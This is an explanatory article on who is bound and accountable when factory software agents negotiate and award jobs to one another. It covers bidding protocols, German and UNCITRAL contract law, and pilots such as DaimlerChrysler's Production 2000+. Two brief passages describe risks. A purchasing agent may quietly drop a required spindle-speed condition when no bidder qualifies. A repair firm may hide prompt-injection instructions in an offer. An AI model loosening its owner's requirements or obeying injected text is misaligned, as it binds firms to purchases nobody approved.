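# Accountability for Decisions Made by Machines That Request Services from Each Other in Manufacturing

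## What does it mean for one machine to request a service from another?

In manufacturing, a service request is a message in which one machine asks others to do or supply something, such as a machining job, a spare part or a repair. Programs attached to the other machines reply with offers, and the requesting machine's program compares them and accepts one. In a conventional plant, a production planner or a buyer does this work. In some newer designs, the programs do all of it and no person approves the result. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have all studied accountability for such decisions, which concerns whom the agreement binds, who pays when it goes wrong, and who has to explain what happened.

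### Networked machines and their agents

Machines must be able to sense, compute and communicate to make requests of this kind. Geisberger and Broy (2015), in *Living in a networked world*, a study for the German engineering academy acatech, describe cyber-physical systems as open, networked systems that capture data about the physical world through sensors, interpret the data, and act on the world through actuators such as motors and valves. In the factory version, called a cyber-physical production system, networked machines adjust physical production themselves. Monostori (2014), in *Cyber-physical production systems*, emphasizes the connections between the system's autonomous and cooperative parts, which link up as the situation requires at every level from the single process to the logistics network.

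The older arrangement is a pyramid, with planning software at the top, controllers and sensors at the bottom, and instructions passing down. Leitão, Karnouskos and Colombo (2021) write in *Digitalization and Control of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* that this structure optimises well but responds poorly when conditions change. Monostori's systems keep part of the pyramid. Conventional controllers stay close to the technical process, where critical control loops need the fastest response, and decentralised interaction happens at the levels above. The decisions at issue are therefore mostly about which machine takes a job or which firm supplies a part, and seldom about how the cutting tool moves in the next millisecond.

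A software agent is a program that acts for a machine or a firm towards a set goal, including by dealing with other programs. Leitão and colleagues treat autonomy and cooperation as its main characteristics. It makes decisions without direct outside intervention and turns to other agents when its own knowledge and skills are not enough. In factories, its autonomy is limited. Under one definition they quote, an industrial agent follows company guidelines, general laws and directives from higher levels, and can lose some of its autonomy in an emergency so that the plant can react quickly.

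### A description that other machines can read

Before one agent can request drilling from another, both need the same description of drilling. German industry has developed the asset administration shell for this purpose, a standardised digital representation of an asset such as a machine, a tool or a product. According to the international standard, IEC's *Asset Administration Shell for industrial applications*, the shell exists so that software applications can exchange information and use it in a trusted and secure way. The Industrial Digital Twin Association (IDTA) sets out the detailed data model in its *Specification of the Asset Administration Shell* (2026), now at version 3.2.

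A shell consists of submodels, each of which holds one kind of information. IDTA's *Capability Description* (2026), published in April, specifies the submodel for what a machine can do. It defines a capability as an "implementation-independent specification of a function in industrial production", so an entry describes what the machine achieves but not how. Each capability is marked as offered, required or not assigned. Properties add figures such as speeds and tolerances, and constraints state what must hold before, during or after the work. Comparing the required capabilities with the offered ones then shows which machines could do the job.

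Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues (2022), in *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing*, give the example of a machine that offers drilling to a depth of at most 15 millimetres. A reasoning program checks whether the offered and required conditions are compatible, and for a 20-millimetre hole they are not. The paper, by a group within the German network Plattform Industrie 4.0, distinguishes a capability from a skill and a service. A skill is the executable program a particular machine uses to carry out the function. A service is a set of capabilities that a firm offers to outside partners with business terms such as cost, delivery date, maintenance and certification. A provider's offer can then serve as the basis of a binding contract, which the requester may accept within a set time. Other engineers use "service" more loosely and also speak of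 service requesters and providers inside a single plant.

Most shells cannot start such an exchange. IDTA distinguishes plain files, shells on a server that other programs can query and change, and proactive shells, which send messages to each other on their own initiative. *Analysis of Asset Administration Shell-based Negotiation Processes for Scaling Applications* (Dietrich, Lechler and Verl, 2026) reports that standardisation has concentrated on data and security, that proactive behaviour "remains conceptual", and that earlier studies tested it only in prototypes with a handful of shells. The shared vocabulary is also incomplete, which is a serious problem for two machines whose owners have never met. IDTA notes that a generic submodel for skills does not exist yet and that semantic dictionaries for industrial use are still scarce.

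### Fixed sequences and choices at run time

In fixed automation, an engineer writes the sequence of steps. For example, the workpiece goes from station 1 to station 2, and if station 2 reports a fault, the line stops and a lamp comes on. Anyone who later asks why the line stopped can look up the instruction and, usually, who wrote it. The drawback is that someone has to foresee every condition from which the line should recover.

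Such programs handle silent faults badly, where a machine reports success but nothing has moved. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing*, Köhle, Anicic and colleagues (2026) simulated a small plant with six modules around a hexagonal conveyor, run by agents built on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). In one of their nine test problems, a stretch of conveyor failed silently. With a central agent coordinating the others, the plant routed its plates around that stretch in all ten runs, although nobody had written instructions for failures. Two other designs, one with a single agent for everything and one in which the module agents messaged each other directly, had the best average over all nine problems, at 93%.

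The agents in this experiment had less freedom than the result may suggest. The researchers had written the full routing logic into the central agent's instructions. A separate program removed physically impossible operations from the list before each step, and in the design with direct messages, each agent could contact only the neighbours on its list. Engineers therefore still set the limits and most of the method, although nobody wrote the particular detour. The whole study took place in simulation, so it gives no information about real conveyors with people beside them.

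Choosing a partner at run time goes one step further than choosing a route. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) gives a worked example, again without a physical test, in which a scheduling agent negotiates with the agents of several presses and milling machines, finds that the best press already has another job, and decides to split one job between two machines. With fixed automation, an engineer would have chosen the press months earlier.

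### An invented example: the worn spindle

In this invented example, factory A runs several machining cells, and cell 1 is working through a batch of pump housings. The cell's agent compares the vibration of the spindle, the rotating shaft that holds the cutting tool, with earlier readings and estimates that the spindle will fail before the batch is complete. The agent then sends three requests. It asks cell 2, in the same hall, to take over the remaining housings. It orders a new spindle from the sales agent of supplier B, with which A has had a contract for two years. It books the fitting with repair firm C, which it found in an online directory and with which A has never done business. C sends a mobile robot. Nobody at A, B or C approves any of this, although a technician at A could read it all in the log the next morning.

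The separate parts of the invented factory are more realistic than the whole. The survey *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) covers maintenance agents that detect anomalies and predict a component's remaining useful life, and management agents that support procurement. The agent in the invented factory goes further and closes the deal on its own.

A owns both cell 1 and cell 2, and it cannot make a contract with itself. So if cell 2 was a poor choice, A bears the loss, and the inquiry involves only its production managers and perhaps the firm that sold it the software. Others become involved only if the choice affects them, for instance a customer whose housings arrive late or a worker injured by the rescheduled machine.

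A framework contract between A and B, which people agreed to in advance, sets the terms on which the machines may deal with each other. It might contain a price list, a ceiling for each order and a rule on when an order counts as accepted. The purchase of the spindle is a transaction under those terms, so a dispute over it will mostly be about whether the agents stayed within them.

A and C have no such terms. They may not even share a vocabulary for "fitted and tested", and C may be in another country. Borges, in *When machines negotiate with machines*, considers the question of liability particularly relevant where machines communicate across company or national borders. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, attribute the difficulty to openness, because such systems work with others that nobody could name beforehand,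 which leads to unexpected interactions. IDTA lists both sorts of arrangement among the uses for its capability descriptions. In one, a federation of trusted partners shares services over a product's life. In the other, which IDTA calls a vision, companies form a new network for each order through digital platforms.

### Whose act, whose bill, whose explanation, whose fault

Borges, a professor of civil law and legal informatics at Saarland University, explains that machines have no rights or duties under German law, so they can neither conclude contracts nor owe damages. Cell 1 therefore cannot be the buyer of the spindle. Attribution is the legal step that decides whether its order counts as the act of some person or firm, or as nobody's act.

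Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a loss. It often follows attribution, but the law can also make a firm pay for harm from a product or a machine without attributing any particular decision to the firm.

Accountability is wider than liability: it is the duty to explain a decision and to bear its consequences. Kacianka and Pretschner illustrate the difference with the 2018 accident in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Accountability, in their sense, required an explanation of the chain of events but did not by itself make Uber or the safety driver liable. They also adopt a definition from the social sciences in which one party must account for a certain area to another, who may demand the account and punish a refusal to give it. Scholars disagree on whether the second party may also punish the first for what the account reveals. Since a machine feels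 neither remorse nor pain, Kacianka and Pretschner look for the person or institution that knows about the machine's actions and can change them.

Responsibility is the least precise of these words. The same paper uses it for whatever entity caused an outcome, which may be a machine. In its formal model, the paper also uses it for a person or firm that knows about a component and could do something about it. The second sense is the useful one here, since it is closer to what people mean when they ask whether someone can fairly be blamed. "Cause" is a better word for the first.

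These distinctions matter when something breaks. Suppose B's sales agent confirms that a spindle suits cell 1, although the spindle can withstand only 12,000 revolutions per minute and cell 1 runs at 18,000. C's robot installs it, runs a short test at low speed and reports the job as finished. Two hours later the bearings seize, and the cell is idle for three days.

- Attribution points to A. If the law treats the cell's message as a message from the firm that runs the cell, A is the buyer, although nobody at A saw the order.
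- Liability for the three lost days may fall on B, if the framework contract makes B answer for what its agent confirms.
- Accountability depends on which decision one asks about. The decision to release the cell after a slow test came from C's robot. C has the robot's log and can change its test routine, so C owes A an explanation even if it owes no money.
- Responsibility may lie outside all three firms. B bought its catalogue from a data firm, where an employee copied the speed ratings into the wrong column and skipped the check. If anyone deserves blame, it is probably that employee, or a manager who left no time for checking.

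If the mistake had occurred between cells 1 and 2, most of these answers would have been A. They differ because several firms each contributed one step and no single person looked at the steps as a whole.

### What learning adds

In the mishap, a person had made a wrong entry in a catalogue. Suppose instead that B's agent had no catalogue and had worked out which spindles suit which cells from five years of orders, counting a spindle as suitable if the customer kept it. If the customers who kept this spindle all ran their cells slowly, the agent could wrongly conclude that it suits cell 1, even though nobody ever wrote that down.

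Sekar and Nezamoddini (2025), in *A Negotiation-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Dynamic Scheduling of Reconfigurable Manufacturing Systems*, show in a simulated factory how a rule like this comes about. Their agents assign jobs to machines, and an auction settles the matter when several machines compete for the same job. People write down only what counts as a good schedule, as a sum to minimise:

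Z = α · makespan + β · tardiness + γ · setup + δ · idle capacity

Makespan is the time at which the last job finishes, and the four weights add up to 1. During training, the program tries out assignments, receives a reward or penalty based on this sum, and adjusts a neural network until its assignments score well. Afterwards, each machine chooses using only its own state, a few jobs from the queue and some of the negotiation history. The method beat simpler scheduling rules on makespan and tardiness, though breakdowns made its results more variable.

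If a manager asks why a certain job went to cell 2, an engineer can show the weights, the training conditions and the inputs at that moment, but no line in the program contains the reason. People still made choices that shaped the decision. They set α high and β low, accepting late jobs in exchange for throughput, decided which breakdowns to simulate, and switched the system on. The debate over the "responsibility gap" is about whether such distant choices are enough for blame. The term refers to the claimed situation in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

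Sekar and Nezamoddini's agents act on numbers fixed during training, so an investigator who keeps a copy of the network and the inputs can at least run the decision again. A learning machine in the stricter sense changes its behaviour in response to data after installation, which the EU Machinery Regulation calls "self-evolving behaviour". If cell 1's agent is such a machine, the rule it used to pick firm C in March may no longer exist when A's lawyers ask to see it in June, unless somebody saved a copy.

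## How do machines reach agreements, and where has this been tried?

When cell 1 needed a new spindle and someone to fit it, its agent had to find out who could do the work, collect answers and choose one. Engineers have had a standard method for this since 1980, and a German guideline from 2020 extends it to machines that belong to different companies. The car manufacturer DaimlerChrysler ran one cylinder-head production line on such a method for five years. The best-known trials between companies are demonstrations.

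### The contract net protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how networked computers can share out a problem that none of them could solve alone. Its method, borrowed from business, lets a computer with a task find an idle one that can do it without a central scheduler, which might become a bottleneck. The computer with the task becomes the "manager" and announces the task, others bid for it, and the winner becomes the "contractor". These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor may also split its job and announce the pieces, becoming the manager of further contractors.

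Smith simulated a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. One exchange in it runs as follows:

1. Computer 25, which can process signals but has no sensors, announces a task to the whole network. The announcement describes the task briefly, sets conditions (a bidder must have a sensor and be in area A), lists what a bid must contain and gives a deadline.
2. Computer 42 bids, stating its position and its three sensors.
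3. Computer 25 ranks the bids and awards the contract to computer 42, specifying which two sensors it must use.
4. Computer 42 does the work and reports the result. It can also send interim reports along the way.

Both the managers that announce tasks and the machines that bid on them make choices. Smith's sensor computers ranked the announcements and bid to the nearest manager, while the managers chose among the bids to get a good spread of sensors over their area. A machine tool could similarly give priority to a job that needs no tool change.

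"Contract" is only a technical term here, and some rules that suit a single network would cause trouble between firms. Bids are binding, but a computer may have several outstanding, so it can win two jobs at once and have to queue them. Smith accepted the delay because letting winners decline would have required extra messages, and he left losing bidders uninformed for the same reason. When a manager terminates a contract, the contractor also ends all its subcontracts. In the simulation, the only drawbacks of these rules were delay and message traffic. But a repair firm that wins two jobs for the same morning will let a customer down, and a supplier may already have cut the steel when its order is cancelled.

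Smith also dealt with announcements that attract no bids. The manager can then ask the other computers to reply at once if they are busy, are ineligible or rank other tasks higher. If all of them are ineligible, the manager may loosen the conditions and try again. This is harmless among sensors, but a purchasing agent that drops a condition because no bidder meets it has changed what its owner is buying. If it drops the requirement that the spindle withstand 18,000 revolutions per minute, the result is the seized bearing described earlier.

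A manager that already knows the right contractor can take a shortcut and send it the award directly. The contractor then accepts, or refuses and gives a reason. Cell 1's order to supplier B under a framework contract resembles this shortcut, while its search for a repair firm is closer to the full procedure.

### The German bidding procedure, VDI/VDE 2193

The German engineering associations VDI and VDE have adapted Smith's protocol for industry. Part 1 of their guideline 2193 defines the structure and types of messages that machines can exchange. Part 2, *Language for I4.0 components* (2020), defines the order of these messages when one machine asks for bids. An "I4.0 component" is a machine or other asset together with its administration shell.

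Unlike Smith's work, the guideline aims at "legally binding value creation chains across company boundaries", and a chapter on contract law precedes the technical part. VDI/VDE consider a coordinated procedure necessary, for legal and business reasons, where the machines belong to legally independent organisations, and useful where machines are versatile and nobody has fixed in advance which machine does which task. The guideline offers a one-step procedure and an iterative one, with a separate protocol for cancelling.

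*Scaling Asset Administration Shells* (2026) describes the messages in the one-step procedure. The requester sends a call for proposals. A provider may make an offer, refuse, report that it has not understood, or not answer. The requester then accepts or rejects each offer, and the sequence ends with a confirmation or an error message. Unlike in Smith's network, losing bidders receive a rejection, which is useful to a firm that has kept a robot free for the job.

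The call and the offers both contain a technical and a commercial description of the service, according to *Demonstrator and Testbed AAS networked* from Otto-von-Guericke University in Magdeburg. The university runs the procedure on a public server and gives outside partners the documents they need to connect their own bidder. Its requester starts a new round every minute, according to the university's *Participate*. The university also has a physical version with a handling robot and three work stations. The product's shell contains the list of processing steps and starts the bidding. The stations check whether they can do the work by the deadline, calculate a price and make offers. The demonstrator shows that the message sequence works on real equipment, but it is a teaching and research installation, so it gives little idea of how the procedure would cope with a supplier who exaggerates.

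Two gaps remain for anyone building such a system. The guideline has no formal definition that software tools could use directly, as *Scaling Asset Administration Shells* points out, so two programmers may implement the same text differently. *Analyse von Entscheidungsprozessen beim VDI/VDE 2193 Bieterverfahren* (Grunau and Wisniewski, 2021) also identifies the choice to accept or reject a bid as a particular challenge, since the implementation of such components is not clearly defined. A standard message can therefore carry the acceptance, but each firm has to work out how its agent decides.

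### Choosing between two repair offers

Suppose two firms from the online directory answer cell 1's request to fit the spindle. Firm C offers to do it for 4,800 euros in six hours. Firm D wants 5,600 euros but needs only two hours. Factory A loses 300 euros for every hour the cell stands idle, so its agent adds the cost of downtime to each price. Firm C's offer then comes to 6,600 euros and firm D's to 6,200, so firm D should get the job.

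A's managers have also told the agent that a failed repair costs 8,000 euros. The agent estimates from records of earlier jobs that C's repairs fail in 2% of cases and D's in 10%. It compares the offers by expected cost:

expected cost = price + 300 × hours + failure risk × 8,000

| | Offer 1 (firm C) | Offer 2 (firm D) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price | €4,800 | €5,600 |
| Downtime at €300 an hour | €1,800 | €600 |
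| Total without failure risk | €6,600 | €6,200 |
| Estimated failure risk | 2% | 10% |
| Expected loss from failure | €160 | €800 |
| Total with failure risk | €6,760 | €7,000 |

Firm C now wins by 240 euros. The bidders supplied the prices and times, and A's managers entered the two cost figures. The percentages that reversed the result came from data, and nobody at A chose them or needed to look at them.

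The result is also sensitive to errors in the risk estimates. Without the risk, D is 400 euros cheaper, which is 5% of 8,000, so C wins only if D's estimated risk is more than five percentage points higher. With C at 2%, D's must be above 7%. Suppose the directory lists one failure in 50 earlier jobs for C and two in 20 for D, which puts D at 10%. If one of D's failures happened because a customer had ordered the wrong spindle, D's rate should be 5%. Its total then falls to 6,600 euros, and D wins.

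Even with perfect records, 20 jobs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The usual 95% confidence interval for two failures in 20 runs from about 1% to 32%, and the tipping point is well inside it. An agent that uses only the 10% estimate ignores this uncertainty. Explaining the choice would require the estimates at the time of the award and the records behind them. Those records belong to the directory's operator, a company that took no part in the deal. Firm D may never find out that it lost the job because of one wrong entry.

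### Production 2000+

DaimlerChrysler led a consortium that built Production 2000+, a production line based on the auction principle and designed to keep running when a machine breaks down. Conventional lines pass every workpiece through the same machines in the same order, so one breakdown can stop the whole line. In Production 2000+, at least two machines could perform each step, and three parallel conveyors let workpieces pass a busy machine, queue for it or travel back.

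Bussmann and Schild (2000), in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, describe control software in which each workpiece, machine and conveyor switch has its own agent. When a workpiece enters the line or leaves a machine, its agent invites the machines that could come next to bid for the remaining operations. A machine's agent bids by giving the length of its queue and the number of the next operations it can carry out. The workpiece's agent chooses the machine with the shortest queue and uses the number of operations to break ties. If no machine bids, the workpiece's agent asks again.

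Each machine's queue includes workpieces it has finished that are still waiting for a next machine. If a machine further down the line is overloaded, the queues before it therefore fill up one after another, the machines there stop taking work, and the loader eventually feeds in fewer parts, without a central program calculating the reduction.

The rule could also lead to a standstill if two machines were full and each held a workpiece that only the other could process. To prevent this, a full machine still bids but adds a warning, and a workpiece with no alternative may enter anyway. Bussmann and Schild prove that the system never deadlocks and that, given a certain layout of the return loops, these extra entries never push the total number of workpieces above its limit. They could prove this because people had written every rule in advance. There is no such guarantee for the agent that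 learned C's and D's failure rates, because its choices depend on records that change.

DaimlerChrysler's simulations used real product types and cycle times, with breakdown patterns from existing machines. In one typical run, 36 machines worked for 63 hours and produced 70.54 workpieces an hour, about 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. Existing lines at the time reached at most 75% of their theoretical throughput. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's contribution, because the new line also had spare routes and interchangeable machines, which would help under any sensible control program.

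In 1999, the company installed a line of this kind in its Stuttgart-Untertürkheim plant, as a bypass to an existing line for cylinder heads. In tests, the new line's throughput came close to what the simulations had predicted. The company later moved it to another site, added two machines and used it for five years, until those cylinder heads went out of production.

The auctions worked, but that was not enough to justify the expense of a second line, and DaimlerChrysler never built one. The line's main advantage was its flexibility, which cost money immediately but would pay off only if products changed. A line rarely made more than two or three major variants at a time. Simpler systems, in which an overhead gantry loads the machines, achieved similar productivity gains with cheaper conveyors.

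The auction was also easier to design than one between firms. Bussmann and Schild considered more elaborate formats, such as the Vickrey auction, in which the winner's payment depends on the second-best bid to encourage honest bidding. They decided against these because a single authority designed all the agents, so the agents had little reason to bid dishonestly. A machine gained nothing by understating the queue length it reported, whereas Firm D gains by promising to finish a four-hour job in two hours.

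### Marketplaces and pilots

In 2019, the IOTA Foundation launched the Industry Marketplace, a platform on which machines with different owners could trade. It combined administration shells with eCl@ss, an international classification of products and services, so that the buyer's and seller's machines would use the same description. Each participant had a digital identity. The foundation's distributed ledger (a record shared by many computers), called the Tangle, recorded the exchanges and could handle payment.

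No real trade took place on the marketplace. According to its disclaimer, it runs on a test network, sales are fictional, and participation is voluntary and non-contractual. The platform could show that calls, offers and acceptances travel between different organisations' software, but participants had nothing to lose by a bad offer or a late delivery. The ledger is the part most relevant to accountability. If the record is as resistant to tampering as its operators claim, A and C could not later disagree about which offer the agents had accepted. A could still dispute whether C had described its robot accurately, because the ledger would preserve false entries as well as true ones.

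The Industrial Internet Consortium, an international industry group, started a testbed for negotiation in the same year. Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *IIC develops artificial intelligence testing program for factories* (2019) describes the design. The Japanese electronics company NEC led the project, with Kabuku, the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB and the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. Each company received an agent that searched for terms acceptable to both sides. Buyers would state ranges, such as a delivery window, instead of fixed requirements, so that sellers could make better use of idle equipment. In a second use case, factories with half-empty lorries would combine their loads.

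The consortium's approval process is a little unclear. If both agents agree, the deal counts as "contracted automatically", but "the final contract will be carried out by human users". The most natural reading is that the agents settle the terms and people conclude or perform the contract, in which case a person could still notice a mistake. The article announces the launch and invites companies to take part, so it contains no results.

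A third project dealt with wire harnesses, the bundles of cables and connectors that run through a car. *AAS4WH*, from the Stuttgart research campus ARENA2036, presents a concept in which a machine negotiates with another machine, a harness or the plant's control station. The researchers defined the messages that components exchange and the limits within which components may decide on their own. Neudecker, of the harness maker Kromberg & Schubert, and Stolze, of the Magdeburg research institute ifak, presented the resulting application in October 2024 in *Automatisierten Verhandlungsverfahren in der Produktion*. They describe a bidding procedure within one company, in which a half-finished harness requests services and the system assigns production orders to machines. An architecture for the negotiating shells existed by then, but neither account gives throughput, error rates or savings.

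The wire-harness project therefore resembles Production 2000+ more than the Industry Marketplace. Everything happens within one company, so an engineer can correct a poor assignment the next day. Another German project, the Legal Testbed, focused on the legal side of automated deals and will come up later in the discussion of proof.

### What language-model agents do in factories

In all these projects, people fixed the possible messages in advance. Agents built on large language models can also read an offer in ordinary prose, ask a question nobody anticipated and propose a different arrangement. *Agent Manufacturing* distinguishes "thin" autonomy, in which an agent chooses within a fixed protocol, from "thick" autonomy, in which it can also change the protocol as it goes, and argues that the two pose different safety problems. Engineers kept the older systems safe largely by limiting what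 the agents could say to each other, and that method is not available if the agents can go beyond the fixed messages.

So far, there is little evidence of such negotiation in industry. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) screened 2,341 publications and analysed the 88 that reported a concrete industrial application. They rated each on the nine-level technology readiness scale. Fourteen were at the research stage, 66 (75%) were between laboratory validation and demonstration, and eight (9.1%) had reached levels 7 to 9, which run from a prototype in its working environment to regular operation. The survey also covers power grids, data centres and circuit design, and only 19 of the 88 publications concern production, so some of the eight at levels 7 to 9 may not be in factories.

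User assistance was the most common purpose that Henkel and colleagues recorded, at 31%, followed by process optimisation and monitoring at about 16% each. Planning made up 6.5%, down from 36% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents and digital twins, where it was the most common purpose. Negotiation appeared in only three of the 88 publications, compared with about 42% in the earlier survey. Henkel and colleagues suggest that negotiation is rarer because the new systems centre on the user and mostly contain few agents, which leaves less to negotiate. They suspect that planning declined partly because the models are unreliable.

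The two surveys used different selection criteria, so part of the gap may come from the choice of papers. Companies also have reasons to keep working systems secret, which could make deployment look rarer than it is. The search for the newer survey ended in September 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since, so its figures are best read as a description of what researchers had published by then.

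The weaknesses that the 88 publications report would matter more in an agent that buys things than in one that gives advice. Doubts about whether results carry over to real conditions were the most common, with 44 of 308 mentions. Invented or unstable output followed with 33, including different answers to the same question on repeated runs. If the agent in the repair example behaved this way, it might choose C on one run and D on the next from identical offers, so an investigator who repeated the run would learn little about the original decision. Another 16 mentions concerned privacy and security, including prompt injection, where text that the model reads contains instructions intended to redirect it. An unknown repair firm could easily hide such text in its offer.

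Measured results from factories are scarce, and some of the figures cited are not about negotiation. The simulated plant described earlier, for example, was used to test routing. *Agent Manufacturing* repeats the claim that Siemens's work for PepsiCo increased throughput by 20%, but the gain came from testing changes to a plant in simulation before making them.

On physical work, the same paper cites a 2025 benchmark of π0, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. After training on industrial tasks, π0 succeeded in about 60% of simple grasps, and its errors in precise placing reached 2.2 centimetres and 12.4 degrees. Newer models may do better, but fitting a spindle requires accuracy to a small fraction of a millimetre. For now, conventional machinery or a technician would probably still have to carry out any agreement that language-model agents negotiate.

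Henkel and colleagues propose that language models interpret requests, maintenance records and unclear situations, while established algorithms do the scheduling and other well-defined calculations, possibly through the older negotiation protocols. In the repair example, a model could read the two offers and extract the prices and hours, and a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the totals. An auditor could then check the arithmetic exactly and would only have to judge whether the model had read the offers correctly. *Agent Manufacturing* describes similar designs, in which conventional certified controllers carry out what a language model plans, but lists how to divide the work between them as an unsolved problem.

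Machines must also find a suitable partner. Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, criticise language-model agents in general for advertising their abilities through "unverified, non-binding natural language descriptions". They also find no established practice for tracking an agent's versions or detecting changes in its behaviour after a model update. The paper is a manifesto for a new field of research, so it may overstate the gaps, and it is not specifically about factories. Industry's standardised capability descriptions would close the first gap if firms used them. The second is harder for a factory to close alone, because the model's supplier may change it without the factory changing anything.

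### Regular production and pilots

Production 2000+ is the clearest case of machines that allocated work among themselves in regular production, and it ended when production of the product it was built for ended. Some companies use language-model assistants. *Agent Manufacturing* gives the example of Siemens's Industrial Copilot, which supports engineers at Thyssenkrupp. In the typical design process that the paper describes, a human engineer approves the proposal. The wire-harness procedure and the Magdeburg installation are pilots or demonstrators, as was the Industry Marketplace, whose sales were fictional.

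None of these examples goes as far as the repair deal in the invented factory, which is made without human approval. Several obstacles are technical, but the DaimlerChrysler line also suggests that a firm with a working system might still prefer a cheaper arrangement with a fixed supplier. Government targets may encourage adoption. A Chinese plan that *Agent Manufacturing* cites calls for 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, though that figure does not show how many of them would be allowed to make agreements.

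## Is an order placed by a machine binding, and on whom?

A contract normally needs an offer and an acceptance, and each has to express what a party wants. Noerr's *Artificial intelligence*, an article by a German law firm, names three things that German law looks for in the person making a declaration: the intention to act, the awareness of making a declaration, and the intention to carry out a transaction. When cell 1's agent accepted firm C's offer to fit the spindle, nobody at factory A or firm C had any of these in mind. The two programs could not supply what was missing, because a program has no will and no legal capacity. Lawyers have mostly tried to solve the problem with existing legal constructions for people and simple machines.

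### Messenger, representative, blank form or tool

Orders from programs that follow fixed conditions are easy to attribute. A warehouse system that reorders screws whenever fewer than 500 are left determines only when to order and perhaps how much. Its user chose the conditions and wanted the orders to have legal effect, so Noerr attributes each order to the user.

In 2012, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on an online flight booking handled by an airline's program. The customer did not yet know who would travel with him, so he typed the German for "not yet known" into the name fields for the second passenger, and the program confirmed the booking. The court interpreted the entry as a human recipient could reasonably have understood it, rather than as the program would probably process it, and found that no contract to carry a second passenger had been formed. By the same reasoning,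 an order from cell 1 means what a person at supplier B could reasonably take it to mean. But the booking program followed fixed rules, so the judgment does not settle what happens when a program works out for itself what to order and from whom.

Cell 1's agent did that when it chose C over D because of failure rates that nobody at A had looked at. The agent did more than a messenger does, although the comparison is attractive because a messenger needs no legal capacity. A messenger delivers a declaration that somebody else has completed, and nobody at A had decided to book C for 4,800 euros before the agent did.

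A representative, such as a purchasing manager, decides the content of an order, and the contract then binds the firm. But under German law, representatives make their own declaration and need at least limited legal capacity, which a program lacks. A person who buys without authority is also personally liable to the other side. If cell 1's agent exceeded its limits, C would have a claim against a program that owns nothing. Legislators could grant machines legal capacity. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that Delaware has proposed a type of company for AI agents, but a claim against such a company would be worth only as much as its assets.

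The law of vending machines is closer to what B's sales agent does. The operator of a vending machine makes a standing offer to everyone, limited to the stock and the listed prices. The comparison holds if B's agent sells spindles from a fixed price list, but not if it calculates a new price for each buyer, because then no finished offer exists before the buyer asks.

Noerr considers the machine's order more like a blank form that its owner has signed and somebody else fills in. The signer gives up control over the final content and accepts that it may not match his or her wishes, but the prevailing view in Germany still attributes the completed form to the signer. A did much the same when it switched the agent on. Noerr has two reservations. Hackers or viruses may have altered the order, so it is doubtful whether the user should always have to answer for it. And a person who fills in a form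 contrary to what was agreed is normally liable for compensation, whereas nobody can claim compensation from a program. A might have a claim against the firm that sold it the software, but only if the software was faulty.

Most German scholars take a simpler view and treat AI as the user's tool, according to Kern's *From Code to Consent*. They therefore regard the order as A's own declaration, as long as it looks like one to the recipient. On this view, A showed a general intention to make contracts when it put the agent into service, and this intention covers everything the agent then does. Kern adds that no German statute regulates the matter, and that legal writing can only indicate what the courts may decide.

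American lawyers are having a similar argument. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, who drafted the current edition of the *Restatement of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law. DeMott regards agentic AI as a tool that a developer makes and a user puts to work, not as the legal agent of either. As Mik reads her, DeMott thinks a program's ability to operate independently makes no legal difference.

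Noerr, by contrast, sees considerable uncertainty once a system can learn and change its own rules. The tool theory stretches the idea of intention here. If A installed the agent to buy spindles and it leased a lorry, it would be a fiction to say that A had wanted the lorry. But it would be worse for B if the order's validity depended on whether a fixed rule or a learned one produced it, because B receives only a message and could not tell whether the order was valid.

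### What the Model Law provides

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts uniform rules for trade. In July 2024 it adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which also covers machine-to-machine transactions (UN Information Service, 2024). A model law is a template for national legislators and binds nobody until a state enacts it. The Model Law's ten short articles, published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), apply to systems whether or not they always produce the same output from the same input, so Noerr's distinction between automated and autonomous systems loses its importance.

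Under Article 5(1), nobody may deny that a contract is valid or enforceable "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in its formation. Article 5(3) applies the same rule to single actions, such as an acceptance or a notice of termination. Article 5(2), which states may omit, covers contracts that machines perform.

The word "sole" considerably limits the effect of Article 5. Suppose the framework contract between A and B requires a purchasing manager to confirm every order above 10,000 euros, and cell 1 orders a spindle for 14,000 euros without confirmation. Article 5 does not help B, because the order fails for lack of the confirmation the parties had agreed on. UNCITRAL gives a contractual requirement of human involvement as an example of a ground that the article does not affect.

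Article 5 makes a contract possible but does not identify the parties. Article 7(1) identifies them by any procedure they have agreed on, either in a framework contract or in the rules of a platform that both have accepted. For instance, A and B could agree that every message signed with cell 1's digital key counts as A's message. A and C have no such agreement, so article 7(2) applies and attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

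UNCITRAL explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively and in the light of all the circumstances. Its guide names five factors that may matter:

- who deployed the system;
- who controlled its operating parameters and the action;
- who derived benefit or value from the action;
- the nature and purpose of the contract;
- trade usages and the parties' established practices.

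A late change to the guide made it harder for users to escape attribution. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (September 2024) still assumed that a person who "uses" a system knows something about how it operates and has some control over its settings. The final version drops this assumption and keeps control only as one factor among five. Under the draft, A might have argued that it had bought the agent ready-made and did not know how it chose repair firms. Under the final guide, this argument is much weaker, since A still deployed the agent and gained from the repair.

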